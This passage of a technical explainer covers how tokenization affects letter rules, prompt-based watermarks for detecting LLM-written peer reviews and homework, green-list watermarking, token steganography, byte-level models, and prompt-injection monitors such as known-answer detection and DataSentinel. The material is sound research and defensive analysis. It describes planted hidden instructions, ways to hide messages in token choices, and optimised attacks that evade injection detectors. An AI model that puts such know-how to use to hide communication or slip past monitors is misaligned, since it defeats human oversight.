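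About 53,000 reviews fell under the ban, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). If each contained ten dictionary phrases, the chance of any false match across all of them would be about 0.0002. ICML's own figure is 0.0001. A detector that looks for typical machine style offers no such guarantee, and it would repeatedly flag a person who naturally writes that way.

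Rao and colleagues tested three kinds of phrase on models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows how often reviews contained the phrase when the instruction was in white text at the end of the paper, and how often the phrase remained after another model paraphrased the review.

| Phrase | Possible versions | Present in the review | Survived paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation at the start | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% |
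| Set opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% |
| Rare technical term in quotation marks | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% |

The way the software reads the PDF can matter more than the phrase. When Rao and colleagues hid the instruction in a special font instead of white text, Gemini 2.0 Flash included the phrase in at most 3 percent of reviews, while o1-mini included it every time. Agarwal and colleagues mention PDF reading as a possible cause of the differences between newer models.

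NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes one of the NeurIPS phrases, "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. One reviewer found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used the same phrases for every paper, it lost the protection that random choice gives. Another reviewer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them about the prompts not to penalise the papers.

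### What a missing mark means

A review with both phrases is very strong evidence that somebody gave the paper to a language model, but a review without them is weak evidence that nobody did. Agarwal and colleagues list several ways the mark can be lost: the reviewer may find and remove the instruction, the model may ignore it, or someone may rewrite the text afterwards. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

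Kim and colleagues' study of the same conference suggests that the test missed many violations. The test flagged about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey that excluded reviewers ICML had caught, 22.5 percent of those under the ban said they had used a language model. A commercial classifier judged only 52.2 percent of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban to be human-written. Neither figure is exact, because survey respondents chose to take part and such classifiers often mistake polished human text for machine text, but both suggest far more language model use than the test found.

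Models' failure to include the phrases explains little of this gap. If models include them 80 percent of the time, a flag rate of 1.5 percent suggests that reviewers pasted in the paper and copied out the answer for only about 2 percent of reviews. Most of the other users probably never gave the marked PDF to a model, or did not copy the model's wording. Among reviewers who were allowed some help, 91.5 percent of those who answered the survey reported using a language model, but the same test flagged only about 2.9 percent of reviews under their policy.

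A missing mark should therefore barely change the estimated chance that a reviewer used a model at all. If 20 percent of reviews involved a model in some way and the test flags 1.5 percent, all correctly, then about 19 percent of the unflagged reviews (18.5 out of 98.5) still involved one. A missing mark is stronger evidence against direct copying, since only about one copied review in five would lack it.

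Teachers face the same limit. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes hidden instructions in homework assignments and warns that a missing watermark doesn't prove that a student did the work. A student who retypes the question leaves out the hidden instruction. The method also assumes that chatbots follow instructions in pasted text unless they look clearly hostile. Developers who train models to resist prompt injection may therefore weaken these watermarks, because a teacher's hidden instruction looks much like an attacker's.

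### Reading a watermark from token choices

A company that runs its own model doesn't have to ask for a mark. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes a common method, the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. A typical version works like this:

1. Before each new token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key to compute a number that looks random.
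2. It uses the number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token, and then picks a token as usual.

A bonus of δ multiplies the odds of picking a green token by e^δ but, unlike constrained decoding, doesn't block any tokens. If green tokens have half the probability, a bonus of 2 raises their share to 88 percent. If a red token has 99 percent of the probability, the same bonus raises the green share only from 1 to 7 percent. Predictable text therefore carries a weaker watermark than text in which many words would fit.

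The detector can run without the model. It tokenizes the text with the model's tokenizer, as *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) describes, rebuilds the green list for each position from the key and the preceding token, and counts the green tokens. It then computes the same z-score as before. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. A text with 140 green tokens has z = 40 / 7.07 = 5.66, which would almost never happen by chance.

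This mark doesn't require the model to know about letters or follow instructions, but it depends on the exact tokenizer. A company that changes tokenizers between model versions has to keep the old one to recognise old texts. Even with the right tokenizer, the detector may not recover the tokens the model generated.

### When the detector gets different tokens

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "nobody" as the two tokens ` no` and `body`. The tokenizer encodes the finished word as the single token ` nobody`, just as it merges `new` and `est_` in the toy vocabulary.

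Yan and Murawaki measured how often this happens by generating 1,000 texts at each of five lengths with three 7-billion-parameter models and retokenizing them. The table shows the share of texts with at least one mismatch.

| Model (language) | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (English) | 3.9% | 8.1% | 17.7% | 33.6% | 53.0% |
| Swallow (Japanese) | 3.9% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 15.5% | 34.2% |
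| Qwen2.5 (Chinese) | 8.7% | 11.1% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 66.4% |

Mismatches are rare, affecting only about 0.2 percent of tokens for Llama 2, but the chance of at least one grows with the length of the text. If each token had an independent 0.2 percent chance of a mismatch, a 200-token text would have none with probability 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67. About 33 percent of such texts would then have at least one, close to the measured 33.6 percent.

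The close agreement is partly luck. Mismatched tokens come in groups (a single "nobody" accounts for two on the model's side and one on the detector's), so they affect fewer texts than the same number of isolated mismatches would. For Qwen2.5, with a rate of 0.4 percent per token, the same calculation predicts 55 percent at 200 tokens, well above the measured 39.4 percent.

Many mismatches are temporary. If a model has generated only the first two bytes of a three-byte character, the unfinished text does not convert back to the same tokens, but the mismatch can disappear once the model adds the third byte. Yan and Murawaki found that 88 percent of Qwen2.5's mismatches and 82 percent of Swallow's disappeared before the text ended. Both models often produced such partial characters. Only 9 percent of Llama 2's mismatches disappeared, partly because Llama 2 often generated the special markers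 for the start and end of a text, which the tokenizer did not restore under its default settings.

### A count survives, but a position code can fail

A single mismatch hardly affects a green-list score. When ` no` and `body` become ` nobody`, the detector scores one token instead of two. It also uses the wrong green list for the next token, because the preceding token has changed. In the worst case, ` no`, `body` and the next token were all green, and ` nobody` and the next token are now both red. The text with 140 green tokens out of 200 then has 137 out of 199, and z falls from 5.66 to 5.32.

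The damage is somewhat larger if the green list depends on several preceding tokens. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes this general form, in which a local change can alter the list for every token whose window includes it. With a four-token window, one mismatch would disturb four later readings instead of one, which still leaves most of a 200-token text intact.

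An acrostic avoids the problem because its detector reads letters from the text and needs no tokens. But the detector must find the sentence boundaries correctly.

Position matters when a watermark carries a message, such as the number of the account that generated a text. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) presents a scheme that puts one bit into each token. A secret codebook assigns every 24-bit account number a longer string of 127 or 200 bits, so the detector can tolerate some errors. For each token, the software divides the vocabulary into two halves and favours one half for a 0 and the other for a 1. The detector reads the bits back and looks for the closest string in the codebook.

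If retokenization merges two tokens into one, every later bit moves one place earlier. For example, if the string 10110010 loses its third bit and the bit after the end is a 1, the detector reads 10100101, which differs from the original in four of eight places. Each bit after the loss is right only about half the time, so losing a bit near position 30 of a 127-bit string produces almost 50 errors on average. The codebook guarantees a correct reading only up to 17 errors.

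Tokenization mismatches can also corrupt hidden messages. In steganography, a sender encodes a secret message in the choice of tokens, and the receiver has to recover it exactly. When Yan and Murawaki hid 128 random bits in generated texts without protection against mismatches, the receiver failed to extract the bits correctly from about 10 percent of texts with Llama 2, 7 percent with Qwen2.5 and 5 percent with Swallow.

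### Preventing and tolerating mismatches

The software can prevent mismatches while it generates the text. In Yan and Murawaki's steganography method, it checks every candidate token before choosing one and removes those that would not survive conversion to text and back. The sender and the receiver apply the same filter, so they always work from the same list, and the receiver recovers every message correctly. The filter removes few candidates. Among the 64 most probable tokens at each step, the removed ones held 0.2 percent of the probability for Llama 2 and 1.8 percent for Qwen2.5.

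For watermarks, they propose waiting longer before correcting a mismatch. The software generates a set number of further tokens to see whether the mismatch resolves itself. If it persists, the software goes back to the point before the mismatch and picks a different token. They report that this improves detection overall and makes the watermark more robust to attacks, though based on the arithmetic above, it would probably do little to improve detection that relies on a simple count.

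Janas and colleagues' code fails only when the number of tokens changes, so the tokens themselves don't have to match exactly. After each new token, their software retokenizes the text generated so far and compares the token counts. If the counts differ, it rejects the new token and picks another from the same probabilities, without running the model again. For a 200-token text from Llama 2, the checks took 139 milliseconds in total, about 1.2 percent of the generation time. This immediate check might work poorly for Chinese or Japanese, where it could reject tokens whose mismatch would soon have disappeared.

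A detector can also tolerate shifts if it compares bit strings by their Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. The more usual Hamming distance counts the places where they differ. The eight-bit example needs only two Levenshtein changes, one to restore the lost bit and one to remove the extra bit at the end. Janas and colleagues recommend this measure because readers also edit texts, and a deleted word shifts the code just as a merged token does. When they inserted random words amounting to 10 percent of a text's tokens, the Levenshtein detector still recovered the right number in nearly 60 percent of cases.

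On unedited text, a detector that tolerates shifts is less accurate, because the tolerance makes different strings in the codebook look more alike and easier to confuse. With 127-token texts from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the Hamming detector recovered 90.2 percent of the account numbers, while the Levenshtein detector, which tolerates shifts, recovered only 61.6 percent. At 200 tokens, the figures were 99.6 and 90.6 percent. Both detectors did better on models without instruction tuning, whose less predictable text leaves more freedom to embed the watermark.

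## Changing the model: character-aware training and byte-level models

Constrained decoding and watermark detectors work around the tokenizer without giving the model better access to letters. A developer who controls training can improve that access, either by teaching a subword model to spell its tokens or by replacing the tokens with bytes. These changes range from a little extra training to a new model, which may run several times slower.

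Most of the studies below use CUTE, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether a model can spell out a word or insert, delete, replace and swap its letters. In CUTE, as in CharBench, the prompt supplies the words. There is much less evidence on how well models follow letter rules in text they write themselves.

### Splitting tokens at random

*STOCHASTOK* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) introduces StochasTok, a method that changes only how the training text is split into tokens. It tokenizes the text as usual and then repeatedly picks a token at random. If two other tokens in the vocabulary together spell the same string, it replaces the token with that pair. In the toy vocabulary, one pick could turn `newest_` into `new` `est_`, and a later pick could turn `est_` into `est` `_`. This gives the model more of the varied splits that, according to Kaushal and Mahowald, encourage it to learn spelling.

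By default, the number of picks is a tenth of the number of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore grows to at most 1,100, which adds little computation to training. The vocabulary stays the same, so the developer can return to ordinary tokenization afterwards. BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips merges, can produce tokens that are missing from the final vocabulary, which makes it harder to apply to a finished model.

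Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on ordinary tokens, on StochasTok's tokens and on BPE-dropout's. They then fine-tuned each one (trained it briefly) with ordinary tokenization on multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words has the most "n"s or ends in "ad". Only the StochasTok model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did as well as the others on standard language benchmarks. A model with 275 million parameters showed a similar benefit.

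The method also worked on a model that had already been trained. Sims and colleagues took the 50-million-parameter model, which had trained on ordinary tokens for 30,000 steps, and trained it for 2,000 more with random splits. It could then learn the word questions almost perfectly, while a copy trained for 2,000 more steps on ordinary tokens could not. Only the splitting differed between the two copies, so this is good evidence that a subword model can learn about letters without a new architecture. But the models were tiny by current standards, and they chose among given words instead of writing under a rule.

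### Teaching spelling directly

Token Internal Position Awareness (TIPA), a method from 2024, trains a model to list the characters in each token of its vocabulary with their positions, starting from the last. For `low`, the answer is 3 "w", 2 "o", 1 "l", so the first number also gives the token's length. TIPA's developers reported that models became better at locating characters, including in Chinese spelling correction, where a system has to find the wrong character in a sentence. The models tested on CharBench did worst at locating letters. TIPA doesn't slow down the trained model, because it changes only the training.

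A control experiment in *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of byte-level models, gives a better idea of how much spelling practice can achieve. The researchers continued training Olmo 3, an open subword model with 7 billion parameters. About 0.04 percent of the new data was exercises in the style of CUTE, with no words from the test itself. Olmo 3's CUTE score rose from 56.9 to 72.9 percent with the same tokenizer and architecture. Its average mathematics score fell from 55.3 to 49.8 percent, which the researchers attribute to the extra training in general, with its narrower data and imperfect settings. A developer who mixed the exercises into the original training might avoid that loss.

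*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma et al., 2025) also makes a small change to the architecture. It adds a cross-attention block that lets the model draw on the characters inside each token while still working with subwords. On 19 synthetic character tasks, ordinary models acquired the skills suddenly and late in training, and adding the block improved their performance considerably. Sequences stay as short as before, which avoids the main drawback of byte-level models. However, synthetic tasks don't show how much the block would help a large commercial model, especially one that has already learned most spellings from a vast amount of text.

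### Converting a finished model to bytes

A byte-level model has a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes plus a few special symbols. If it processed each byte the way a token-based model processes each token, it would need more than four times as many steps for English text. Developers can accept the extra steps or group bytes into patches, so that the largest part of the model runs only once per patch.

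Bolmo, which Minixhofer and colleagues built from Olmo 3, groups bytes into patches. A small network reads the bytes, and another component decides where each patch ends. Olmo 3's original layers process the patches, and a second small network turns the results back into bytes. In the first stage of the conversion, the original layers stayed frozen while the new parts learned to imitate Olmo 3's tokenizer and predictions. In the second, the whole model trained on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1 percent of a typical training budget.

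The control version of Olmo 3, which trained further on the same data, makes it possible to separate the effect of bytes from that of the extra training:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 after further training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE (English) | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE (similar tasks in several languages) | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Jeopardy trivia | 60.3 | 63.1 | 56.8 |

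Bolmo scores 21.7 points higher than the original Olmo 3 on CUTE, but the subword model gained 16 of those points from the same training. The remaining 5.7 come from using bytes. Using bytes also lowered the trivia score by about 6 points, but it explains very little of the loss in mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues observed that byte-level models did not learn the character skills in such a short training run unless the data included the spelling exercises.

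The patches kept Bolmo fairly fast. It wrote about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for the subword model.

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, to bytes without patches. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. The 256 single-byte tokens were already in the vocabulary, so they deleted the merged tokens and left the other weights unchanged. They then trained the model to read and write in bytes, first on dictionaries and dialogues, and later with encyclopedia articles added. The training took about 1,430 GPU-hours.

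They ran the original and the converted model on the same graphics card with the same serving software. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Task | Original | Bytes | Original with reasoning | Bytes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE average | 75.2 | 84.0 | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| Replace a letter (English) | 37.2 | 71.2 | 88 | 97 |
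| Swap letters (English) | 11.0 | 22.5 | 94 | 100 |
| Count characters (Chinese) | 12.0 | 36.5 | 93 | 100 |
| Choose the character with the same sound (Chinese) | 96.5 | 57.5 | 99 | 88 |
| Give the number of strokes (Chinese) | 63.0 | 47.0 | 69 | 34 |

The converted model was better at manipulating characters but worse at recalling facts about them. Each Chinese character takes three bytes, and the model had to relearn the pronunciation and stroke count of each three-byte sequence. Reasoning did not restore this knowledge, because a model cannot deduce a forgotten pronunciation.

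The conversion made the model much slower. Each step took about as long as before but produced only one byte, so the model generated 24 English characters per second instead of 115, and 7.7 Chinese characters per second instead of 33. For a Chinese input of 65,536 bytes, the wait before the first output rose from 4.5 to 29.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the conversion improves character operations but reduces throughput and loses some knowledge about characters. They do not claim that the byte-level model is stronger overall.

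That conclusion fits their results, but the study doesn't show how much of the gain comes from bytes, because it has no control in which the original model trains on the same dictionaries and dialogues. Bolmo's control shows that such training can matter more than the switch to bytes. The conversion also made the model worse at languages that the new training data left out. In a small test of 22 languages without reasoning, the original model wrote normally in 21 and the converted model in 11. The converted model could still copy a sentence exactly in all 22, so it was failing to compose text, not to handle bytes.

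### Training on bytes from the start

The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni et al., 2024) popularized the patch design. A small model estimates how hard each next byte is to predict, and a new patch begins where prediction is hard. The bytes at the predictable end of a long word can therefore share one patch, leaving more of the large model's computation for words that are harder to predict. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of text, the design performed as well as subword models that used the same amount of computation.

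A model that reads bytes instead of subword tokens can still fail at nearly half of the tasks in CUTE, a spelling benchmark. When Minixhofer and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer on it, the model scored 52.3 percent, below the original Olmo 3's 56.9. Two other byte-level models of similar size, EvaByte and TFree-Hat, scored 50.8 and 54.2. Olmo 3 had probably trained on much more text, so these figures don't isolate the effect of bytes.

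A fairer comparison requires two models that differ in little besides tokenization. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained two such models, each with about 350 million parameters. They used the same 10 billion bytes in the same order for both, with the same optimizer settings and the same learning rate at each point in the data. Both models had a main stack of 26 layers with the same shape.

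The subword model used a BPE vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The byte-level model grouped its input into fixed patches of four bytes, and a small decoder wrote one byte at a time with access to the last 64 bytes. The byte-level model had 4.7 percent more parameters than the subword model and used 2 to 6 percent more computation per byte of training text, depending on which parts one counts.

| Test | Byte-level model | Subword model | Clear difference? |
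|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks, with five examples in the prompt | 20.8% | 17.8% | No |
| Character tasks, after fine-tuning | 53.7% | 40.0% | Yes |
| Recall of facts | 7.0% | 16.5% | Yes |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 58.9% | 61.4% | Yes |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 23.6% | 24.0% | No |

The character test has 600 questions on 12 tasks, including counting letters, finding the letter at a given position and reversing a word. (Maliyawala and Lisal call it CharBench, but it is different from Uzan and Pinter's benchmark of the same name.) With only a few examples in the prompt, the byte-level model had no clear advantage. It scored higher after both models had trained on the same 200 examples per task. Direct access to letters apparently makes character skills easier to learn, but a model still has to learn them, and the byte-level model got 46 percent of the questions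 wrong even after this training.

The byte-level model answered 14 of the 200 factual questions correctly, and the subword model answered 33. Maliyawala and Lisal suggest that a model stores names more efficiently when they are whole tokens, though they did not test this. The subword model also predicted ordinary text better, at 0.916 bits per byte compared with 0.963 for the byte-level model. The gap was largest on computer code.

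These results come from one training run per model. The statistical tests account for random variation in the choice of questions but not in training, so training another pair of models might give somewhat different gaps. The two models' embeddings also started from random values of different scales. The vocabulary of 8,000 tokens is far smaller than a current model's. Larger vocabularies contain longer tokens, which hide more letters, so a modern tokenizer might widen the gap on character tasks. It might also change the gap on facts.

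Maliyawala and Lisal show how easily a comparison between subword and byte-level models can go wrong. The subword model had trained on sequences of 512 tokens, which cover only about 900 bytes of code. When they tested it on windows of 2,048 bytes, its error on code rose from 0.600 to 0.843 bits per byte, which made the byte-level model seem better. For their main results, they avoided this problem by giving both models the same stretch of text, within the length that each had trained on.

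### What larger byte-level models gain

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte-level models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters, without patches. These models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models that used the same amount of computation. This agrees with the result of the matched pair, whose patches kept the computation nearly equal.

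The extra computation probably explains much of the byte-level models' general advantage. When Wang and colleagues passed the text through the subword models' layers four times, most of the difference in prediction disappeared, and the subword models overtook the standard byte-level ones on question answering. In the equal-size comparison, the byte-level models also had two aids that the subword models lacked. They processed four bytes at each position for the first 30 percent of training, which let them process more text, and they had extra embeddings for strings of five to eight bytes.

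On CUTE, the byte-level models were nearly perfect at every size. The smallest scored 99.2 percent, compared with 69.9 percent for the subword model of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, the byte-level model scored 99.9 percent and the subword model 80.8 percent. Fine-tuning included CUTE-style tasks for both kinds of model, so the scores measure how well each can learn such tasks, not how well it would do without that training.

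Like Larni and colleagues' study, this one also compared real words with random strings of letters. The scores below are for the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Task | Subword model, real words | Subword model, random strings | Byte-level model, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Insert a letter | 31.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Delete a letter | 41.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
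| Swap letters | 18.0% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Replace a letter | 32.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |

The subword model performed these operations on random strings but failed when the letters were inside the longer tokens of familiar words. This is some of the clearest evidence that tokenization causes errors in editing letters. It doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that counting is hard even when every letter is visible, because CUTE has no counting tasks.

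Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that byte-level models don't have to lose factual knowledge if they get enough computation. On Jeopardy trivia, the byte-level model scored lower at 400 million parameters (40.7 against 44.1 percent) but higher at 3 billion (64.5 against 61.6 percent). The models ranked given answers, which is easier than recalling them as in Maliyawala and Lisal's test. Even so, the loss in the matched pair looks more like a result of limited training than a fixed property of bytes.

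Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several steps ahead and the large model checks them together, could recover some of the lost speed. It suits byte-level models because many bytes are easy to guess once a word has begun. In a simulation with a 200-million-parameter drafter, a 1-billion-parameter model accepted an average of 9.5 bytes of text per check, whether the models were byte-level or subword. Zhang and colleagues report that drafting made their converted model about 3.3 times as fast for a single user on other hardware. With that speedup, it would still run at 70 to 80 percent of the speed of the original model without drafting. The drafter also did not fit on the 48-gigabyte card they used for their main comparison.

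### Obeying a format over a whole output

If better spelling led directly to better rule-following, the converted models should do better on IFEval, which applies its checkers to complete responses. They do not:

| Comparison | Subword model | Byte-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and Bolmo, before instruction training | 35.4% | 31.1% |
| Olmo 3 and Bolmo, with instruction training | 66.9% | 67.4% |
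| Qwen3.8-27B and its conversion, without reasoning | 81.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B and its conversion, with reasoning | 87.8% | 88.2% |

Bolmo, in the second row, never went through instruction training itself. Minixhofer and colleagues took the changes that this training had made to Olmo 3's layers and added them to the matching layers in Bolmo. Bolmo then followed instructions as well as the trained Olmo 3, which suggests that the skill depends mostly on the large shared layers and little on whether the model reads tokens or bytes.

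IFEval is a coarse test for this question because most of its rules concern length, layout and keywords. Neither study reports results for the few letter rules separately, so the average could hide a real gain on them. None of the studies in this section compared matched byte-level and subword models on a sentence acrostic or a text with exactly ten "e"s.

The most direct evidence comes from Chinese verse. Classical forms fix the number of characters in each line, but a Chinese token can contain more than one character, so a seven-character line may take from a few tokens to seven or more. CharPoet, a 2024 system, removes the multi-character tokens from an existing language model, which then writes one character at a time. Its developers report that more than 96 percent of its poems had the right format, compared with 91 percent for Jiuge-GPT-2, another poetry system, and 38 percent for GPT-4.

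The gap between CharPoet and GPT-4 is weak evidence about tokenization, because CharPoet is a specialised poetry system and GPT-4 is a general model with no special training in these forms. The gap of about 5 points between the two poetry systems is better evidence, though they differ in more than their tokens. CharPoet makes a plausible case for counting in units that match the rule. But its result concerns the length of short lines, which requires no knowledge of spelling, so it is not evidence about rules for letters inside English words.

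### New ways to miss a rule

Converting a model to bytes can introduce new failures. Without reasoning, 22 of the converted 27-billion-parameter model's 541 IFEval responses hit the length limit, compared with 5 of the original's. If all 17 extra responses failed for this reason, they would account for about 3 of the 5.7 points the model lost. A response that hits the limit also never reaches its closing marker, so conversion could raise the baseline miss rate even for a rule that requires no spelling.

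Zhang and colleagues also found that 46 percent of the converted model's answers contained repeated phrases, and that the model did not follow a style guide in its system prompt. They had not given it instruction training after the conversion, which may explain both problems and part of the IFEval loss. The usual remedy for repetition, a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, did not help. In a vocabulary of 256 bytes, every common byte appears within a few steps, so the penalty lowers the probability of almost all of them together.

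Byte-level models make forcing a format simpler in some respects. Each step produces one byte, so no symbol can end in the middle of a token, and banning the unaccented letter "e" means blocking only two bytes, one for each case. But the model can choose a wrong byte partway through a character that takes several, which in one case turned a multiplication sign into a geometric shape.

A mask that allows only valid byte sequences prevents broken characters but not wrong ones. In a pilot version, the mask itself failed because the serving software passed it each byte one step late, so it blocked exactly the bytes that would have completed a character. Almost all the output was unreadable, and for a time the researchers believed that the model had not learned Chinese.

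A model that writes plain bytes removes the retokenization problem for watermarks, because a text has only one byte sequence. But the watermark may be harder to place. Wang and colleagues found that 57 percent of bytes carried less than 0.1 bits of information, compared with 16 percent of the text in their subword model. A green list would have to rely on the less predictable bytes, which are mostly at the beginnings of words or word parts.

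### When a new model is worth its cost

Someone who only needs a reliable format rule can usually change the rule instead of the model. For example, these studies don't suggest that a byte-level model would be better at producing a closing marker. If a letter rule is unavoidable, a small program can spell out words, count letters and return the result to the model, which can then correct its draft. The program doesn't make spelling mistakes, but the model still has to call it and use the answer. For prompts that end in the middle of a word, byte-by-byte sampling from an unchanged subword model is enough.

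Reasoning is the next thing to try. It solved most of the character tasks in SubTokenTest, and the original Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.4 percent on CUTE with reasoning, more than the converted model scored without it. Reasoning also adds time only to the replies that use it, whereas a byte-level model without patches is slower on every reply.

By a rough calculation from the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured, a reply of 400 English characters takes 3.5 seconds with the original model and 16.5 with the converted one, a difference of 13 seconds. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens adds about 44 seconds to the original model's time. If the two methods gave equally good answers, the original model, reasoning only when needed, would take less time overall than the converted one as long as fewer than about three replies in ten needed reasoning.

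Developers already training a subword model have good reason to add spelling exercises or random splits, since both add little to training and leave the finished model as fast as before. Converting a model to bytes makes sense for narrower uses, where most requests involve editing characters and users cannot wait for the model to reason. A design with patches, like Bolmo's, is safer there because it loses much less speed. Developers should also test the converted model's factual recall and its performance in every language users need, since the conversions damaged both.

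Training a byte-level model from scratch is harder to justify just for a format rule. It may suit a developer who has plenty of compute but whose hardware limits the model's size, since Wang and colleagues found that byte-level models have an advantage at equal size. An owner who switches to any of these models has to remeasure the baseline miss rate of every rule, including rules that don't involve letters.

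## Monitors that read a broken format as a sign of compromise

A high baseline rate of format errors does the most harm when a monitor treats every error as an attack. Several published monitors do this, but few of their designers have measured well how often the model makes such errors without interference.

### Repeating a key while ignoring the text

Yohei Nakajima proposed the secret-key test for prompt injection, called known-answer detection, in 2022. It relies on models' tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. Before the application processes the suspect text, a separate detection model receives it with instructions to repeat the key and ignore the rest. If somebody has planted an instruction in the text, the detection model may follow that one instead and never write the key.

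*DataSentinel* keeps this test but trains the detection model for it. The model receives the defender's instruction s together with the text x and outputs g(s‖x). The text counts as contaminated if the key k does not occur in that output, and as clean otherwise. Extra words around the key don't change the result, but if even one character of the key is wrong, the text counts as contaminated.

In an example from the paper, the text is a sentence from a film review, and the model repeats the key. When a request to classify the sentiment of another review follows the same sentence, the model answers "negative" instead, and the detector flags the text because the key is missing. The application's own model has not been compromised at this point, since the alarm concerns only the text.

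A defender who treats a missing key as a sign of an attack makes two inferences, and either can be wrong. The first is that the model followed some other instruction, although it may have miscopied the key or started discussing the text. The second is that an attacker wrote that instruction, but people often paste text into a chatbot together with their own instructions. The DataSentinel paper lists these harmless instructions as a possible cause of false alarms.

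### How training changed the error rates

A good detection model should lose the key easily when the text contains an instruction and hold on to it otherwise. To train for both, DataSentinel uses a loss ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the key. The loss is small when the model is likely to repeat the key. Training minimises

−(average ℓ on contaminated texts) + β × (average ℓ on clean texts)

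with β set to 1. The first term makes the model more likely to lose the key when an instruction is present, and the second makes it more likely to repeat the key when there is none. In each of three rounds, the software searches for contaminated texts that the current model would miss and then trains the model on them. The developers used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 500 summarization examples. Training took about three hours on one graphics card.

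They then compared it with known-answer detection using an ordinary, untrained model, on 100 clean texts from each of seven kinds of task:

| Source of the clean texts | False alarms, ordinary model | False alarms, DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar correction | 5 | 0 |
| Hate speech detection | 9 | 1 |
| Natural language inference | 10 | 0 |
| Sentiment analysis | 9 | 0 |
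| Spam detection | 1 | 0 |
| Summarization | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary model failed to repeat the key on 52 of 700 clean texts, or 7.4 percent (Wilson interval 5.7 to 9.6 percent). DataSentinel failed on one, and the upper bound of its interval is 0.8 percent.

DataSentinel also missed fewer attacks. Under the strongest existing attack in the study, the ordinary model missed between 0 and 21 percent of contaminated texts, depending on the injected instruction. DataSentinel missed at most 1 percent on the same measure, and at most 7 percent for any existing attack and pair of tasks. Against attacks optimised to defeat the detector, it missed at most 6 percent on six of the seven tasks and 87 percent on the seventh.

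A low rate of missed attacks doesn't show that a monitor is reliable unless its false-alarm rate is also low. Meta's PromptGuard, a classifier that uses no key, missed none of the attacks in the comparison with existing methods, but it also flagged 60 to 100 percent of the clean texts.

Replacing the detection model with one that better resists injected instructions can make this kind of detector worse. Such a model ignores planted instructions, so it repeats the key whether or not the text contains any. The developers tried known-answer detection with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injected instructions. Neither raised a false alarm, but under an optimised attack one missed 99 percent of the contaminated texts and the other missed 95 percent.

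The low false-alarm rate may not carry over to other material either. The clean texts were mostly single sentences and short messages, whereas an agent reads web pages, logs and the output of other programs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports widely varying false-alarm rates on harmless tool outputs for classifiers that use no key. Key-based detectors might be steadier, but a defender would have to test them on the documents the system actually handles.

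### Where tokenization could enter

The developers describe the key as a random string, but by default they used a single one, DGDSGHN, for both training and testing. An example in the same paper prints it as DGDSGNH, with the last two letters swapped. An exact-match checker would report an attack because of this difference, which a reader could easily overlook.

A tokenizer is very unlikely to have a single token for either string. It would split the key into short tokens that seldom occur side by side, and the model would have to reproduce all of them in order. Suppose the key has four tokens and the model copies each one correctly on 98 percent of clean texts, independently. It would then fail to reproduce the key on about 8 percent of clean texts (1 − 0.98⁴), which is close to the ordinary model's false-alarm rate.

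That calculation shows only that tokenization could affect the false-alarm rate. None of the studies in this section measured how the rate changes with the way a tokenizer splits the key.

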